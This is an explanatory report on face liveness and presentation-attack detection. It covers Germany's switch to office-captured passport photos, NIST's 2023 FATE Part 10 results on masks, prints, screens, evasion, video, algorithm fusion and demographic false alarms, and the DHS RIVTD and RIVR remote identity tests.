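Germany's change has been expensive for photographers and is still incomplete. In June 2026 the government told parliament that about 4,950 of 6,500 offices had the state printer's camera system (Deutscher Bundestag, *Auswirkungen der verpflichtenden Nutzung von elektronischen Lichtbildern im Passwesen und dem PointID-System*, 2026). An office photo costs six euros, while the questioners put the usual studio price at 10 to 30 euros. About 40% of photos still reach the offices from photographers through secure cloud services, so the system depends on those photographers' honesty. The government does not count morphing cases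 separately, so it will be hard to show how many the new rules prevent.

A passport office can largely replace morph detection with trusted capture, but a border agency will need detectors until other countries have switched as well. Even after a country switches completely, its old passports can take ten years to expire.

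## How well does software detect masks, printed photos and screens?

In NIST's test, the best software detected silicone masks and ordinary prints and screens almost perfectly, but no algorithm did well on every kind of attack. This also matters for trusted capture, because an unattended photo booth needs this kind of detection to keep morphs out.

In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack attempts of nine types and 21,000 bona fide presentations. Most of the images were still photos of a cooperative person facing a fixed colour camera. Developers submitted their software in January and February 2023, so the results are now almost four years old.

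### Passive, active and hardware detection

NIST tested only passive software, which analyses a picture without asking the user to do anything. Active systems ask the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, and check the response. Other systems use hardware such as a depth sensor, infrared light or flashing lights to collect information that an ordinary photo doesn't contain.

Passive software has the least information to use, but sometimes it is the only option. If a shop takes a passport photo with an ordinary camera and sends it to the passport office, the office can't ask the applicant to blink. Some border posts also have cameras without detection hardware and rely on software on a remote server. The results don't show how well a phone with a depth sensor would do, or how a system would handle an injection attack.

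### Two kinds of attacker and two measures

NIST tested the detection of impersonation and evasion as separate tasks. An impersonator tries to be accepted as a particular person, perhaps to get into that person's bank account. An evader only tries to avoid being recognised, for instance because he is on a watchlist or wants to enrol a second time under another name. NIST tested all 82 algorithms on impersonation and 27 of them on evasion as well. It reused the impersonation images in the evasion test, since anyone who passes as somebody else also hides his own identity.

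For each task, NIST reports two measures:

- The convenience measure is the miss rate when the threshold allows a 1% false alarm rate. It suits border gates, where nearly everyone is honest and delays are costly.
- The security measure is the false alarm rate when the threshold allows a 1% miss rate. It suits bank accounts, where a single successful attack can be expensive.

The security and convenience measures can give very different rankings. On an undisclosed attack called type 1, iproov-000, from the British company iProov, ranked first on the security measure, with a false alarm rate of 6.9%. On the convenience measure, it missed 100% of the attacks, probably because it refused to process 1.6% of the genuine photos. In this test, unlike the morph test, NIST counts a refusal as an alarm, so no threshold could bring the algorithm's false alarm rate down to 1%.

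### Results for impersonation

The table gives miss rates on still photos at a 1% false alarm rate. The last column shows the results for one strong algorithm, idrnd-001 from the American company ID R&D, on all the attack types.

| Attack | Images | Lowest miss rate | Best algorithm | idrnd-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 7% | kakao-001 | 10% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | stcon-001 | 2% |
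| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 13% | cyberlink-002 | 42% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 1.2% | cyberlink-002 | 42% |
| Print or screen | 1,417 | 0% | four tied | 0% |
| Print or screen, cropped | 1,417 | 0.5% | idrnd-001 | 0.5% |

No single algorithm achieved every result in the "lowest miss rate" column. idrnd-001 was the best or joint best on prints and screens, but it missed 42% of two other attack types. The best algorithm on silicone masks, stcon-001, missed 19% of type 4 attacks. An agency that expects several kinds of attack should therefore check each algorithm's results on every attack type, and give most weight to the attacks it considers likely.

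Results for type 4 are even worse by the security measure. To miss only 1% of these attacks, the best algorithm, aware-001, had to flag 20% of genuine photos, so a bank that used it this way would challenge one in five honest customers.

The zero for silicone masks also needs some caution, because software that really missed 1.4% of such images would still have about a 5% chance of missing none of the 207 tested. That calculation assumes the images are independent, but several photos of the same mask or wearer would provide less evidence than the same number of separate attacks. Ngan and colleagues give an uncertainty of ±0 for this result because they estimate it by resampling the observed scores, and resampling scores that include no misses can't produce any. The zero for prints and screens is more certain, because 1,417 images would limit the true miss rate to about 0.2% under the same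 assumptions.

### Why cropping matters

The ordinary print and screen images usually show the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. Software can learn to look for these instead of examining the face, so NIST repeated the test with versions zoomed in until the edges and hands were out of view.

Error rates rose for every algorithm. Idemia's idemia-011 went from missing none of the attacks to missing 2.8%. It had tied for first place with three other algorithms. One of those, alice-001, dropped out of the top ten, where the weakest entries missed about 6%. In the evasion test, the lowest miss rate rose from 0.9% to 6%.

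The cropped result is more useful to a passport office, because a passport photo shows little more than the head and may not include the edge of a tablet. A buyer should also ask whether a vendor's test images included the frame, because a perfect score on uncropped images may reveal little about how the software judges the face itself.

### Results for evasion

Software generally did worse at detecting evasion. These are the lowest miss rates at a 1% false alarm rate:

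| Attack | Images | Lowest miss rate | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 3,310 | 13% | kakao-001 |
| Type 2 (undisclosed) | 105 | 12% | kakao-001 |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 5% | onfido-000 |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 62% | two tied |
| Type 5 (undisclosed) | 256 | 0% | kakao-001 |
| Protective face mask | 1,209 | 0% | two tied |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,629 | 14% | kakao-001 |
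| Print or screen | 1,417 | 0.9% | kakao-000 |
| Print or screen, cropped | 1,417 | 6% | onfido-001 |
| Type 9 (undisclosed) | 6,473 | 5.2% | kasikornlabs-000 |

Fewer developers took part in this task, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. cyberlink-002 missed 13% of type 4 attacks in the impersonation test and 63% in the evasion test, with the same number of images in both. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that developers aim the two functions at different attacks. A detector that an agency buys to protect logins may not also catch people who are hiding from a watchlist.

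The perfect result on protective masks is less impressive than it looks, because these were ordinary surgical and fabric masks and the software only had to detect that something covered the face. At a real checkpoint, most people who wear one probably aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Developers differ widely in how well their algorithms detect less familiar attacks such as Type 5. The two algorithms from Kakao Brain, a South Korean company, missed 0% and 2% of Type 5 attacks, while the next best missed 34%.

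### The attacks NIST does not name

NIST originally planned to keep all the attack types secret. Ngan and colleagues say this was because the data was sensitive and they wanted developers to build broad defences instead of tuning their software to a known list. They also point out that real attackers don't announce their methods. After seeing the results, NIST named only the types that several developers detected well. All nine appear in public literature, so developers could have prepared for them.

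Leaving some attacks unnamed is sensible for a test that NIST means to repeat, and it avoids advertising which attacks work. But a bank that sees the best algorithm missed 13% of type 4 attacks can't judge how much that matters, because it doesn't know whether a casual fraudster could carry them out at home or whether they take weeks of skilled work. The policy also means that the named attacks are mostly ones developers have solved, so anyone who reads only those rows will overestimate the software.

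### What video adds

NIST had both a video and a still photo from the same session for 538 bona fide presentations and 209 attacks. Video should help detect attacks, because the software can compare many frames and look for natural movement.

Software often missed fewer attacks with videos than with stills, but not always. On the 79 impersonation attacks, at a 1% false alarm rate, kasikornlabs-000 missed 10% with stills and 4% with videos, while kakao-001 missed 1% with stills and 4% with videos. Each video accounts for 1.3 percentage points in a set this small, so kakao-001's apparent decline amounts to two or three videos. In the evasion test, with all 209 attacks, kakao-001's miss rate fell from 11% with stills to 4% with videos, but aware-002's rose from 68% to 81%.

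An agency should therefore test its own algorithm on both before it pays to collect and store video. The typical video in the test lasted 25 seconds, which is a long time to keep a traveller in front of a camera.

### Combining four algorithms

Ngan and colleagues also tried adding up the scores that four algorithms gave to the same image. Each score runs from −1 (certainly genuine) to +1 (certainly an attack). This works when the algorithms make different mistakes, as an invented example with two algorithms shows:

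| Image | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First genuine photo | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Second genuine photo | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| First attack | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Second attack | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Algorithm A can't catch the first attack without also flagging the first genuine photo. Algorithm B has the same problem with the second attack and the second genuine photo. But a threshold of 0 on the sum of their scores catches both attacks and flags neither genuine photo.

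For impersonation, the team combined cyberlink-002, idrnd-001, kakao-001 and stcon-001. At a 1% false alarm rate, the miss rate fell from the best single algorithm's 7% to 0.4% on type 1, from 1.2% to 0.6% on type 7, and from 0.5% to 0% on cropped prints and screens. On type 4 it fell only from 13% to 10%, so the four algorithms probably share a weakness there. NIST says the combination beat the best single algorithm in every impersonation category, but at this false alarm rate it could only tie on silicone masks and uncropped prints and screens, where the best single algorithm already had a miss rate of zero.

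In the evasion test, a slightly different group of four cut the miss rate on type 4 from 62% to 26%. But on cropped prints and screens, the group missed 15%, compared with 6% for the best single algorithm. Two of its members, aware-001 and cyberlink-002, each missed at least 83% of these attacks on their own. A simple sum gives a poor algorithm as much weight as a good one.

The gains from combining algorithms may be somewhat smaller in practice, because the team picked algorithms that had done well on these same images. Combining them also adds processing time and licence fees. The four impersonation algorithms would need about 11 seconds for one photo if they ran one after another, or just under four seconds if they ran at the same time, based on NIST's timings.

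### False alarms by race and sex

NIST checked whether the algorithms flagged some groups of honest people more often than others. It set each algorithm's threshold so that the false alarm rate for white men was as close as possible to 3%, then measured the rate for five other groups at the same threshold. The results varied by algorithm, and Ngan and colleagues saw no obvious pattern of one group being flagged more often.

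An individual algorithm can still be unfair even though the algorithms share no common pattern. The scale on one impersonation algorithm's graph runs up to 12%, so at least one group probably had about four times the false alarm rate of white men. The groups also differed in size, with 9,265 photos of white women but only 665 of Asian men. With 665 photos, a measured rate of 3% could be off by about 1.3 percentage points in either direction.

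The check did not cover age or miss rates. Age may well matter for active systems. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports ID R&D's claim that most active systems in a Homeland Security test had significantly higher false alarm rates for older users. ID R&D sells passive software, so it has an interest in this finding, but the finding is plausible because active systems ask users to follow instructions.

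### The Homeland Security tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests products for remote identity checks. In its first test, completed in 2024, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the median system missed 2% of screen and print attacks, but one missed 88%. Error rates also varied a lot between smartphones, which NIST could not have measured because it used a fixed camera.

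The next test was part of the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which DHS runs with NIST and the Transportation Security Administration. According to Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR*, it was meant to help combat identity fraud when people apply for government services, open bank accounts or verify social media accounts. People used the six active systems from start to finish, so DHS could measure how long each check took and how satisfied the users were. The 12 passive systems processed samples the testers had already collected, as in NIST's test.

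The results, published in March 2026, need care beside NIST's. NIST adjusts every algorithm's threshold to the same false alarm rate, while the DHS results have a different false alarm rate for each system. The attacks were different too. These are the figures for three systems whose vendors have identified themselves:

| System | Kind | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
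| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% | not stated |

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the DHS limit for misses, although eight of the 12 met at least the minimum standard for false alarms. Paravision says the next best passive system had a miss rate eight times as high, which would be about 14%. According to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*, Identy.io stopped every attack but narrowly exceeded the 5% limit for false alarms.

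These results suggest that good passive detection was still rare three years after 2023, though they don't show whether software improved or declined over that time. They also suggest that asking users to interact with the system doesn't guarantee a better result. The active systems took honest people longer to use, and Idemia's rejected about one in 21 of them.

DHS withheld the vendors' names, while NIST names the developers but does not disclose most of the attacks it uses. Vendors with good DHS results have revealed which system was theirs. Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR's biometric PAD track* describes one example. Vendors with bad results have little reason to do the same, so the advertised scores are a poor guide to the market as a whole.

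### Newer rounds

In April 2025, Grother scheduled NIST's own test to restart in the second half of that year, with new datasets and an emphasis on false alarms. The new results would be a better guide for software buyers than the 2023 tables, particularly if NIST reused the undisclosed attack types.

DHS has widened its programme. In September, Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* that the tests would explicitly target deepfakes and AI-generated IDs. In October, Singal (2026) described benchmarks for the second rally, which will use tougher datasets, in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*. DHS plans to publish the third rally's results under the vendors' names, which should let buyers see bad scores as well as good ones.
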